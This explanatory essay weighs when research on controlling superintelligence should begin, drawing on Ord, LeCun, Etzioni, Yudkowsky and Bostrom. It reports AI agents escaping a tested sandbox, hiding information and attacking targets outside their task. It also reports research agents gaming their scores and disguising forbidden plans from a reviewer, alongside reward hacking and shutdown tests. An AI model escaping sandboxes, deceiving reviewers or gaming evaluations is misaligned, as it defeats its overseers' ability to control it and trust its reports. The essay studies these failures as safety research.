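As a second test, developers could train two copies of a model on the same tasks, except that one copy's training would leave out every task that rewards cheating, and then run both copies on ExploitGym. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of future incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehavior and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Only the developers have the records needed to answer these questions.

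### From these agents to a superintelligence

OpenAI's agents wrote down what they were doing in words people could read afterwards, and showed far more concern about a nonexistent scorer than about the people who could switch them off. Nothing suggests that they had plans beyond passing a test. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that they may simply have been trying very hard to complete the task, and that communicating and hiding information helped them do that. The commenter was replying to a post republished from Planned Obsolescence, a blog by one of the investigators. The post calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

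LeCun's diagnosis would be good news if better sandboxes kept working. Engineers know how to build them, and OpenAI has already started. But OpenAI had tested the sandbox that the agents escaped from, and they got out by combining flaws that nobody knew about. A sandbox for a superintelligence would have to withstand something better at finding flaws than the people who built it. Rare failures also matter when there are many agents. Suppose better instructions cut the share of agents that would attack something outside their task from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2,000. Among 20,000 agents, ten would still do so, and it took only one to start the message board.

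The evidence for overreach also has limits when it comes to superintelligence. It shows that a model can learn to treat rules as obstacles without a survival instinct and without anyone intending it, but not that the tendency gets stronger as models improve. Anthropic's newest model is weak evidence of the opposite. Developers may also be able to train the tendency out. Having seen these failures, OpenAI now rewards models for recognizing a broken task and stopping, and for distrusting instructions from unknown agents.

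## Whether research done before the design is known can pay off

Even someone alarmed by this summer's break-ins could call control research premature, because a superintelligence may not work like the agents that carried them out. Whether that is a good reason to wait depends on how useful early research would still be once the design changes.

### When an hour of work is worth most

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014), Ord assumed that work on threats to humanity's survival was worth doing and asked when to do it.

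His reason for waiting is *nearsightedness*, the difficulty of seeing a threat clearly while it is still far off. Suppose a researcher spends ten years making self-improving AI safer. She may then learn that another danger mattered more, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that she should have worked on regulation. In each case, she would have achieved more by waiting until the threat was clearer.

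Ord sets four effects against this:

- *Course setting.* A field that is heading in the wrong direction wastes more effort the longer it continues, so it pays to correct it early.
- *Self-improvement.* A student who earns a degree at 22 can use it for longer than one who earns it at 50. The same goes for an organization that learns to run itself well.
- *Growth.* An hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, because recruits bring in more recruits until most of the interested people have joined.
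- *Serial depth.* Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. Some research may also have to go through many stages in order.

Ord was least sure about serial depth, since the examples he knew from business suggested a delay of a couple of years at most. He thought it "quite plausible" that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work to build or redirect the field was worth ten times as much. Both figures are rough guesses. He recommended spending the next decade mostly on the field and leaving most of the technical work to the decades after that.

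He made an exception for technical research that helps the field itself. People may need early results to judge whether a danger is real, and it is hard to recruit scientists to a subject with no scientific work yet. This is a large exception, because almost any good early research could qualify.

### Five years instead of thirty

Ord assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert gave even odds of roughly human-level AI by 2040. In "Broad Timelines" he takes seriously the possibility that it will arrive within five years, and his advice changes a great deal if the time left is that short.

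If Ord's two estimates apply to a 30-year wait and both effects build up at a constant yearly rate, then specific research done five years early keeps roughly $0.1^{5/30}\approx 0.68$ of its value, so it loses a third instead of nine tenths. Field-building done five years early multiplies its value by only $10^{5/30}\approx 1.5$. Field-building is therefore worth 100 times as much as specific research when both are done 30 years early, but only about twice as much at five years, a difference well within the error of Ord's guesses.

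The weakest assumption here is that research loses value at a constant rate. The loss depends on how much the design changes, and a new design could appear two years before superintelligence is built. Research on language models might then lose most of its value, even over a short period. It might lose almost none if today's agents are an early version of the superintelligence.

The number of research steps that must be done one after another matters much more when only five years are available. Suppose researchers have to discover a failure, learn to measure it, find a repair, and check that the repair survives further training. If each step takes 18 months, the sequence takes six years, and hiring more people won't make it fit into five.

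Someone who doesn't know which horizon is right can't simply average the two results, because an hour of work is probably worth more if only five years are left. Fewer people will have time to contribute in that case.

### Mathematics that nobody used

Three research programs from before LLMs offer some evidence about how well early work carries over. MIRI's was the most theoretical. From about 2014, its researchers asked how an ideal reasoner should think about itself, accept correction, and assign a probability to a mathematical claim it hasn't had time to check, such as that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7. In 2016 they published an elegant answer to the last question, but it was much too slow to run on a real computer.

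In 2017 MIRI started a second line of research, seeking new foundations for AI that would not depend on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train neural networks. That June, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, which developers train by gradient descent. MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reports Soares's view that the project had "largely failed". He didn't know whether his team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because MIRI kept most of the work private.

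Developers have made almost no use of this mathematics in building LLMs, but they have made more use of the questions behind it. A 2015 paper by Soares, Yudkowsky and others named a machine's willingness to accept correction *corrigibility*, and Palisade's shutdown tests measured something very similar. In 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues, some of them at MIRI, described how a trained network could pursue a goal its developers had not chosen. Langosco's CoinRun experiment was partly an attempt to produce this failure in practice. Hubinger later joined Anthropic and worked on its study of reward hacking.

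Engineers would probably have found these problems anyway. The coffee robot example needs only simple arithmetic, and somebody would eventually have moved the coin. But the theory gave people a reason to move it while a failure affected only a character in a game. MIRI may have brought these experiments forward by a few years, which has some value but is far less than MIRI hoped for.

### Problems for a cleaning robot

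"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Paul Christiano, John Schulman and two others, stayed much closer to the machine learning of its day. It described five problems that an office cleaning robot might have. The robot should not knock over a vase to cross the room faster, or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess. It should learn the job without somebody checking everything it does, and without experimenting by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. It should also notice when habits that were safe in an office are dangerous in a factory.

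The camera problem is reward hacking, which developers of LLMs now deal with constantly. They still worry about supervising work that is too long or difficult for people to check, and about systems that fail in unfamiliar settings. The wet mop problem mattered less for a while because LLMs learn mostly from text instead of by trial and error, but it may matter again now that developers train agents with access to computers. Researchers proposed penalties for side effects and tested them in small simulated worlds, but these penalties haven't become a well-known part of how companies train LLMs.

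Few of these discoveries depended on the paper. A programmer will notice a model rewriting its own tests even if no one has named the behavior. The paper contained few solutions, and it probably helped the field as a whole more than it helped with any particular problem, because it gave students of machine learning something they could test. A later blog post, also called *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describes the paper as a cornerstone of safety research. The company Synthesis AI notes on its blog that Amodei and Olah went on to found Anthropic.

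This looks like the growth Ord recommended, although it's hard to say how much of it the paper caused. *AI in 2025*, a post by the research group FAR.AI, reports that more than 300 people attended its alignment workshop in December 2025. It attributes the turnout to an explosion of interest since the first workshop, which was held months after ChatGPT came out. Nielsen would also object to counting Anthropic as a benefit, because he thinks safety researchers helped start the race.

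### Learning from comparisons

The third program produced something that every user of a chatbot has met. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip, but nobody could write a formula for a good backflip. So they had a person compare pairs of short video clips, much as people now compare a chatbot's answers. The network that learned to predict her choices gave each clip a score $R$, so that the chance of her preferring clip A to clip B was

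$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_A-R_B)}}$$

If A scores two points more than B, the network predicts that the person will choose A about 88 percent of the time. When she chooses B instead, training reduces the gap between the scores. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, were enough to train a backflip.

Developers later used almost the same method to turn text predictors into assistants. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Developers have since simplified the method, but its main weakness was already visible in 2017. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hover between the ball and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the ball.

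In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, Christiano (2023) defends his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the comments, however, he said he thought Schulman's team at OpenAI would otherwise have come up with it or something equally good, and that without it, cruder methods would most likely have worked just as well. The argument against his work that he found most convincing was that most of the follow-up research had needed bigger models than GPT-3, so "you could have just waited". In a good example of nearsightedness, he had expected methods in which AI systems debate each other to start working on one of GPT-3's smaller relatives, and he was wrong about the size by a factor of about 100.

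A critic in the same discussion replied that the only other company to have built its own system for training on human feedback was Anthropic, which many of the same people had founded. He also pointed to the hostile behavior of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which had apparently not been trained this way, though that was a guess from outside the company. Christiano and the critic also disagreed about the harm. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought human-level AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic's estimate was closer to 8 to 16 weeks. Even the larger estimate is short, but the critic was at least as worried that ChatGPT had drawn more companies into the race.

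In the three programs, developers made more use of work that was closer to systems researchers could already run. Three examples are too few to establish a rule, but they fit Ord's account of nearsightedness and are some evidence for LeCun's view that safety depends on the design. The 2017 method was useful because it was developed on an early version of the design, which combined neural networks and reinforcement learning, even though nobody involved was working on a chatbot. The off-switch game, published in 2016, does not depend on a particular design, but it assumes a machine that already wants to help.

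### Reactors, bacteria and cracks

People on both sides also cite examples from other technologies. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of the chain reaction, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more than one new neutron, but he did not know which element would work. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team started the first reactor in Chicago on 2 December 1942.

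The story shows that an eminent expert can be badly wrong about what is possible. It gives much less support to early research on control, because physicists discovered one of the facts that make a reactor controllable only after they had discovered fission. In a graphite reactor, a generation of neutrons lasts about a thousandth of a second. If every neutron came out immediately and each generation were 0.1 percent larger than the last, the power would nearly triple every second, too fast for a person moving a control rod. But in 1939 physicists discovered that under 1 percent of the neutrons come out seconds late. As long as the reactor depends on those late neutrons to keep going, the same rise takes more than a minute.

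Szilard could not have learned this in 1934, and Fermi's team solved the problem in less than four years. That is good evidence for waiting, provided the machine can be started gently. Fermi ran his reactor at half a watt, and it could not hide how it would behave at higher power. Szilard's early start still helped, because when the news of fission arrived, he was among the first to understand what it could lead to. In 1939 he urged physicists to keep their results secret and helped write Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt. Ord would call these efforts course setting, though the call for secrecy did not stop a group in Paris from publishing its results.

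The February 1975 conference at Asilomar, in California, is a better example of precautions taken before any accident. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species in 1972, and two years later some of them, led by Paul Berg, called for a pause in the riskiest experiments. About 140 people attended the conference and agreed on rules requiring stricter containment for more dangerous work. They also wanted bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the US National Institutes of Health approved such a strain in 1976. A few years later, when the feared harms had not appeared, the institutes began to relax the rules.

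Asilomar shows that scientists can agree on precautions and start building them soon after a technique appears. It can't show that research is useful before a technique exists, because the biologists already had theirs. The lack of accidents doesn't prove that the precautions worked, since the experiments may have been safer than people feared. The laboratories were also relatively few and mostly dependent on public money, so they could keep an agreement more easily than rival AI companies can.

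In the history of jet engines, some of the useful research came long before the design. A. A. Griffith, an engineer at a British government laboratory, published a theory of why glass breaks in 1921, nine years before Frank Whittle applied for his jet engine patent. Griffith calculated that a crack of half-length $a$ will spread once the stress reaches

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac{2E\gamma}{\pi a}}$$

where $E$ is the material's stiffness and $\gamma$ is the energy needed to make new surface. A crack four times as long therefore spreads at half the stress. George Irwin extended the theory to metals in the 1950s, and engineers now use its descendants to decide how often to inspect the spinning discs inside jet engines.

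Other dangers became clear only when people died. In October 1960 a turboprop airliner taking off from Boston flew into a flock of starlings, which choked its engines. The crash killed 62 people, and American regulators then set standards for how engines must withstand sucking in birds. In principle somebody could have tested an engine with birds years earlier, without any new theory, but nobody had made it enough of a priority.

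Griffith's work is the best example of early theory paying off, but historians pick it out because it proved useful, and nobody counts the theories of 1921 that led nowhere. His theory carried over because cracks follow the same laws in any engine. MIRI was looking for equally general laws about machines that pursue goals, and it's still unclear whether any exist.

### Leaving the work to machines

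A newer reason to wait is that AI may soon do this research for much less money. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues complain that alignment has far more promising research directions than people to pursue them. They don't recommend waiting, but their results strengthen the case for it. Anthropic announced the results in April in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

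In one experiment, a weak model taught a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a machine more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. According to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five more days, for about $18,000. But when Anthropic tried the best method on one of its production models, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise.

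*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a much broader test, on ten failures including deception, reward hacking, power seeking and *sycophancy* (agreeing with users who are wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and tried them on a small model, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. The agents shared their results and could continue for up to 48 hours.

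Several tests measured each failure, and the agents' score was the geometric mean of the improvements. If a method closed 80 percent of the gap to a perfect result on two tests and 10 percent on a third, the average would be 57 percent but the geometric mean would be only 40 percent, so the agents couldn't get a high score by concentrating on the easy tests. Methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities didn't count.

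Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents' leading methods improved on the original model for all ten failures, including on a test the agents had never seen. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, compared with 20 percent for the people.

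Cost makes the comparison look even worse for people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the computing used for training, and a researcher earned $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one researcher working eight hours.

However, the people had to submit an idea without trying it, while the agents could learn from every attempt. The agents' result was also the best of about 150, which favors them even if their methods are no better. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top one would score about 8 points too high. An 8-point advantage is much too small to explain the difference on deception, but the people's lack of any chance to revise might explain a lot of it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison and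 that researchers at the leading companies might have done better.

In a test closer to the real problem, they had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version Sonnet produced scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The version Anthropic released after full training scored 72 percent. Sonnet had been working to raise scores on the same kind of audit that measured the final result, so the 65 percent is weaker evidence than the results on unseen tests. No one checked whether the repairs would survive a lot of further reinforcement learning, which is when MacDiarmid's model learned to cheat. The study was first titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and its later, narrower title is more accurate.

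If research gets this cheap, a person who spends a year on one well-understood failure may be wasting most of it. But the agents relied heavily on work people had already done. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods built on an idea people published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on preferences, mostly with a simpler method derived from the 2017 one. Without a review of earlier literature, the agents closed 21 percent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 29 percent, although this was a single run. People had also decided which failures to look for and built most of the tests.

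There were no such tests for undiscovered failures. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested also did badly at open-ended research. Clubic's *Anthropic montre comment une IA peut désormais améliorer d'autres IA* reports that the agents gave up promising lines of work too early and neglected outside feedback.

### Who checks the helpers

An agent that cheats on its research could leave people with a reassuring report about a dangerous machine. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score. In others, it copied the format of a test into the training data or disguised a forbidden plan so that the reviewer would approve it. None of the cheats became a reported result, but the researchers warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection and that another model did the checking.

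The more troubling objection applies even if the helpers don't cheat. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps people make the next one safe. They argue that people could end up convinced that a dangerous system was safe even if no generation was plotting against them. The researchers work at AISI, the British government institute that tested Astra.

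The argument starts from the fact that people can't release a superintelligence to see whether it causes a catastrophe. They have to judge from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and those judgments are often wrong. If developers train research agents to produce work that people approve of, the errors that remain will tend to be the ones people don't notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human would think to look for, and produce far more papers than anyone can read carefully.

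Even ten correct papers can mislead if they depend on the same assumption. Suppose the chance that a new model is scheming is initially 50 percent, and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, ten of them reduce the chance to about 0.1 percent. But if there is still a 10 percent chance that their shared assumption is wrong, and the papers are worthless in that case, the chance of scheming is about 5 percent, or 50 times higher. Copies of one model are especially likely to share an assumption without anybody noticing.

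Human scientists make errors of this kind too. Physicists believed for decades that light traveled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory convinced them otherwise. Bowkis and colleagues accept that science usually corrects itself, but they think the correction here might come only after somebody had deployed the dangerous machine. Barak would probably answer that smaller failures will expose many of the errors first. That helps with errors that show up in weaker systems, but a shared mistake about how a stronger system will behave might not show up until that system exists.

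Researchers have worked on how to supervise such judgments since at least 2018, when they proposed having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, or breaking a hard question into parts that people can check. Bowkis and coauthors, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, say it is still unclear whether any of these proposals will work for this purpose. Eight years without a clear answer may mean that the proposals came too early, as Christiano found with the size of the models, but it also suggests that the work could take a long time.

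Researchers can test some of this now. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using a research project that people finished too recently for a model to have learned the result in training. Non-experts would try to reach the right conclusion with the model's help, and the experimenters, who know the answer, could see which errors the non-experts missed. Better AI may make this experiment cheaper to run, but people need the results before they decide how much of the research to hand over to AI.

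## What would have to be known before it becomes a priority

Someone can accept that early research is sometimes useful and still think the next researcher should work on something else. Deciding what that researcher should work on would require estimates of six quantities, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

### Six quantities

| Quantity | What people can measure now |
|---|---|
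| Spread of arrival dates | What different groups forecast, and how well their earlier forecasts turned out |
| Lead time | How long developers take to get from discovering a failure to using a repair in all their products |
| Length of warning | The gap between a sign that somebody named in advance and the ability it was supposed to announce |
| Chance that ordinary development fails | How often each new generation of models gets past the existing controls |
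| Chance that research changes the outcome | Whether a repair developed on one kind of system still works on the next |
| Value of the best other use | How many people already work on each problem, and what the latest recruits achieved |

Let $a$ be the chance that superintelligence arrives while a researcher's work is still useful, $f$ the chance that ordinary development fails to control it, $d$ the fraction of that danger she removes, and $V$ the size of the loss. Control research deserves her time if

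$$a\,f\,d\,V > W$$

where $W$ is the good she would do in her best other job. The lead time and the length of warning determine whether she has to start now or can do the other job first.

Some invented numbers show how much depends on $d$. Suppose that $a$ is 50 percent, $f$ is 10 percent, and 1,000 researchers together would remove a tenth of the danger, so that each removes one ten-thousandth. If a failure would kill all eight billion people, each researcher saves 40,000 lives on average. If the results are a thousand times less likely to carry over to the real machine, each researcher saves 40. Someone who could prevent 100 deaths by making hospital software safer should change jobs in the first case but not in the second. Most of the evidence about $d$ comes from three old research programs, so reasonable people could easily disagree about it by a factor of a thousand.

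Oren Etzioni, who polled AI researchers in 2016, distrusts this kind of multiplication. In a 2020 article, he compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should act as if God exists because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. He objected that an infinite penalty can justify anything, since one could also imagine a god who punishes every Christian act. *Response to Oren Etzioni*, a forum post that reproduces the article in full, replies that people wear seat belts even though the chance of having a car accident today is much lower than the chance of human-level AI arriving soon.

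The reply works for the numbers above, in which the loss is finite and no probability of disaster is absurdly small. It works less well, and Etzioni's complaint is fair, when someone puts the chance of failure at one in a billion and makes up for it by counting trillions of people who might live in the future.

### Choosing a start date

People can work out when to start by choosing the arrival date they want to be ready for and subtracting the lead time. Suppose everyone agrees that superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2035 and a 50 percent chance by 2050.

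| Lead time | To be ready by 2035 (10% chance) | To be ready by 2050 (50% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years | Start in 2020 | Start in 2035 |
| 3 years | Start in 2032 | Start in 2047 |

Two people share the same forecast of when superintelligence will arrive, but one thinks work on controlling it should have begun in 2020 and the other thinks it can wait until 2047. Debating the forecast would not narrow this gap, because 15 of the 27 years come from how much risk they will accept and the other 12 from how long they think a solution takes.

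The same forecast can be used to estimate the risk of waiting. Suppose the chance that the machine has arrived rises evenly between 2035 and 2050, by about 2.7 percentage points a year. If the work takes 15 years and starts in 2027, it finishes in 2042, with a 29 percent chance that the machine arrives first. Each further year of delay adds 2.7 points to that chance. If the work takes only three years, it finishes in 2030, when the chance is still below 10 percent, and a year's delay adds much less.

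Developers could measure part of the lead time by publishing the dates when they discovered each fault, found a repair, and had every customer using it. For well-understood failures, finding a repair may already be quick, since Anthropic's agents beat the best human ideas within hours. But these dates can't show how long it takes to repair a failure nobody has noticed yet.

### Signs that would start the clock

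Most people who want to wait propose starting when a particular event happens, not on a set date. This is safe only if the event comes early enough to finish the work before superintelligence arrives. If the work takes 15 years and the event comes five years before superintelligence, the work will finish ten years late.

In 2023 LeCun compared discussing AI safety to discussing airliner safety in 1890. He said arguments about risks and safeguards were premature until there was a basic design, and basic demonstrations, of a system that could credibly reach human-level intelligence. In aviation, waiting for a design and demonstrations would have left plenty of time, because the Comet first carried passengers almost half a century after the Wright brothers flew. In AI, the gap between a design and a finished machine might be two years, and people already disagree about whether today's agents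 count as an early design. If LeCun's own company builds a system that satisfies him, he will presumably know before almost anyone else, but he will also be busy trying to finish the machine.

Etzioni was more specific. He named four "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does when she decides to learn to drive and then notices that she needs to practice parking.
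- Self-driving cars that drive as well as people.
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues.
- A limited version of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation with Amazon's assistant Alexa on a rich topic.

The warning sign for conversation has appeared. Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large and asked what he should do, but Alexa couldn't answer. Chatbots have handled questions like this easily for several years, and they can discuss almost any subject at length.

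Driverless taxis carry paying passengers, but remote staff still help the cars when they get into trouble. Many doctors consult chatbots about clinical decisions, but no AI does a doctor's whole job. AI agents now invent training methods and test them, though people still choose most of the problems and build most of the tests.

Etzioni wrote that Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars was entirely correct "until the canaries start dying". The canaries were warning signs, and one of them was AI's ability to hold a conversation. By that standard, Ng's remark stopped being entirely correct around late 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. Etzioni could answer that conversation was a poor warning sign because it turned out to be easier than he had thought. He may be right, but people could dismiss the next warning sign for the same reason.

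He also expected "ample time" after a canary's death to design robust off-switches and decide what AI must never do. *Response to Oren Etzioni* replies that a canary's death is supposed to show that a breakthrough is near, so it can't also guarantee plenty of time. Similarly, a government that funded its disease agency only after the first local outbreak would be waiting for a warning that comes when the danger is already near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a set of notes on the Effective Altruism Forum, offers a point more favorable to him. The makers of driverless cars and AI doctors will have to solve smaller safety problems before these come into ordinary use, although those solutions might not work for a far more capable machine.

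Researchers proposed a more careful method in 2021. They would ask experts to diagram which milestones depend on which others, then watch for those that many others depend on. This should produce better early warning signs than one person's intuition, but the experts still have to agree on the diagram.

A third kind of sign is the capability thresholds in AI companies' published safety frameworks. According to *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), these frameworks mostly cover the same dangers: help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, hacking, and loss of control. When a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to add safeguards. Thresholds improve on canaries because companies write them down in advance and attach an action to them. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. Thresholds also give little warning, because a model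 that crosses one in testing already has the ability. There may be enough time to add an existing safeguard, but not to develop one that takes 15 years.

### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that no sign will ever settle the matter. He began with an experiment published in 1968, in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire while smoke slowly filled the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who ignored it. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reported it, even when they were coughing.

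The usual explanation is that each student saw that the others looked calm and didn't want to be the one who panicked. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes it socially safe to leave. It is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false, but everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has heard it. He predicted that AI would produce many warning signs but nothing that works like a fire alarm. People could dispute every sign until the machine was running, so anyone waiting for permission to worry would never get it.

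Even leading experts can fail to see a breakthrough coming in their own field. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he was running one. People who knew less than they did had even less chance of foreseeing these advances.

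Yudkowsky also offered a reason why AI researchers would keep saying the goal was distant. Work at the frontier always feels hard, because researchers aren't paid to do what is already easy. But a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week roughly what the whole field could barely do five years before. Anyone who judges the distance by how hard the work feels today is not accounting for future improvements in tools.

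At one conference, a panel of well-known researchers mostly agreed that human-level AI was very far off. Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. The other named scoring 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which are puzzles like Etzioni's question about the trophy. Within months, a new method came much closer to that score but did not reach it. Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence, because people who can say what AI will be unable to do in ten years should find it easy to say the same for two.

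People retell the Wrights' and Fermi's predictions because they were wrong, while nobody quotes the many people who correctly said in 1850 that flight was at least fifty years away. Yudkowsky accepts this and claims only that "fifty years" feels the same to the person saying it whether the true figure is fifty or two.

This can happen even when nobody makes a mistake. Suppose the last missing idea has a 5 percent chance of turning up each year, whatever happened the year before. The expected wait is 20 years today and will still be 20 years in 2040 if nobody has found the idea by then, so the idea will arrive without warning. If solving control takes 15 years from today, there is a 54 percent chance that the idea will come first, compared with 14 percent if it takes three years.

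Real progress in AI gives more clues than this. METR's time horizons have lengthened fairly steadily, and forecasters have revised their dates in response. But the model shows why we can't decide when to start from the fire-alarm argument alone. Yudkowsky gives good reasons to expect a short warning, but that is a problem only if the lead time is long. Fermi's three years were enough because his team needed less than four years from the discovery of fission to build a reactor they could control.

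### The alarm of July 2026

The summer of 2026 tested the argument. A week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people had signed it, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), and the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number at 1,324 a few days later. The signers included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to found the company Safe Superintelligence.

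According to Willison, the frontier lab employees behind an open letter wanted Washington to work with other countries on technical tools and rules for controlling the speed of automated AI development. He says they were concerned about intense competition at a time when automation is speeding up AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz says that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter and calls it the most important open letter in years.

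Altman changed his tone too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes him as a leading proponent of faster AI. He said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its own training because of it. He later told a podcast that the industry might have to slow down to give society time to adapt.

This counts somewhat against Yudkowsky. An engineer who worries alone may keep quiet because her colleagues look calm, but it is harder to believe they are calm when more than a thousand of them have signed the letter. It served partly as an alarm before anyone had built a superintelligence. It's unclear how much the break-in contributed to the letter, because the text begins with the automation of research and collecting so many signatures usually takes time.

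In other ways, he was right. LeCun and Jordan blamed the same break-in on bad engineering, so the evidence of danger was still disputed. The signatories wanted tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary, which is closer to preparing for a slowdown than to starting one. And if the AI Futures Project's latest forecast is right, the letter came less than two years before AI that can do AI research better than people, which would be too late to start on a solution that takes fifteen years.

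Fire alarms also work because people practice responding to them before there is a fire. Governments and companies could similarly agree in advance what they will do when a particular sign appears, and who decides that it has appeared. The capability thresholds are a first attempt, though each company would decide for itself whether it had crossed one.

### Being wrong in either direction

If people start now and superintelligence turns out to be fifty years away, they will have wasted salaries and lost the other work the researchers would have done. Some of the research will concern a kind of machine that nobody builds. If people wait and it comes in five years, they may have no way to control it.

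Starting too early is easier to correct than starting too late, because a funder can stop next year but can't recover the lost time if the research has to go through stages in order. That favors starting if the work is harmless, but it may not be. Some safety research has helped companies sell their products, and a reassuring but wrong result could lead people to deploy something dangerous. A funder worried about this could begin with research that measures the danger, such as testing whether controls still work on new models, and decide about the rest after seeing the results.

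Yudkowsky suggests that people who prefer to wait spend a couple of hours every six months working out the best plan they can for controlling a very capable machine built with present technology, and publish it even if it isn't good enough. He also thinks they should be able to say what has to be done and how far in advance each part must start. Someone with such a schedule might have a good case for waiting, but he suspects that most people who say "later" don't have a schedule, because saying "later" becomes a habit.

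### What delay costs

Waiting also has a downside if people delay the machine itself. Bostrom, whose 2014 book made many people worry about superintelligence, examines this downside in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). About 170,000 people die every day, many of them from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. He therefore compares building one to surgery for severe heart disease rather than to Russian roulette, because the patient may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery.

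In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, its medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, so they can expect to live about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Launching it immediately gives a longer expected life than never launching it if the chance of disaster is below 97 percent. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit drops to 33 percent.

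People can also wait while safety research makes a launch less dangerous. On Bostrom's assumptions, they should launch once the risk has fallen to

$$p^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{m_0+r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate today (1 in 40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1 in 1,400), and $r$ is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, $r$ is about 0.105 and $p^*$ is about 19 percent. When the risk starts at 50 percent, people should wait 9.4 years for it to fall that far. When it starts at 20 percent, they should wait eight months.

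Most people will find a 19 percent chance of killing everyone far too high. The figure is this high partly because Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. He says a full analysis would have to include future generations, who would lose everything in a disaster but little from a delay of a few years. His answer also depends on how people value a very long life. If they value each year 3 percent less than the one before, the 9.4 years become 11.3.

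The paper is mostly a case against long delays, but it also gives people who want superintelligence soon a strong reason to fund safety research first. In Bostrom's model, if researchers had already reduced the initial risk from 50 to 20 percent by the time the machine was ready, people could launch it almost nine years sooner at the same risk. At the present rate, about 540 million people die in that time.

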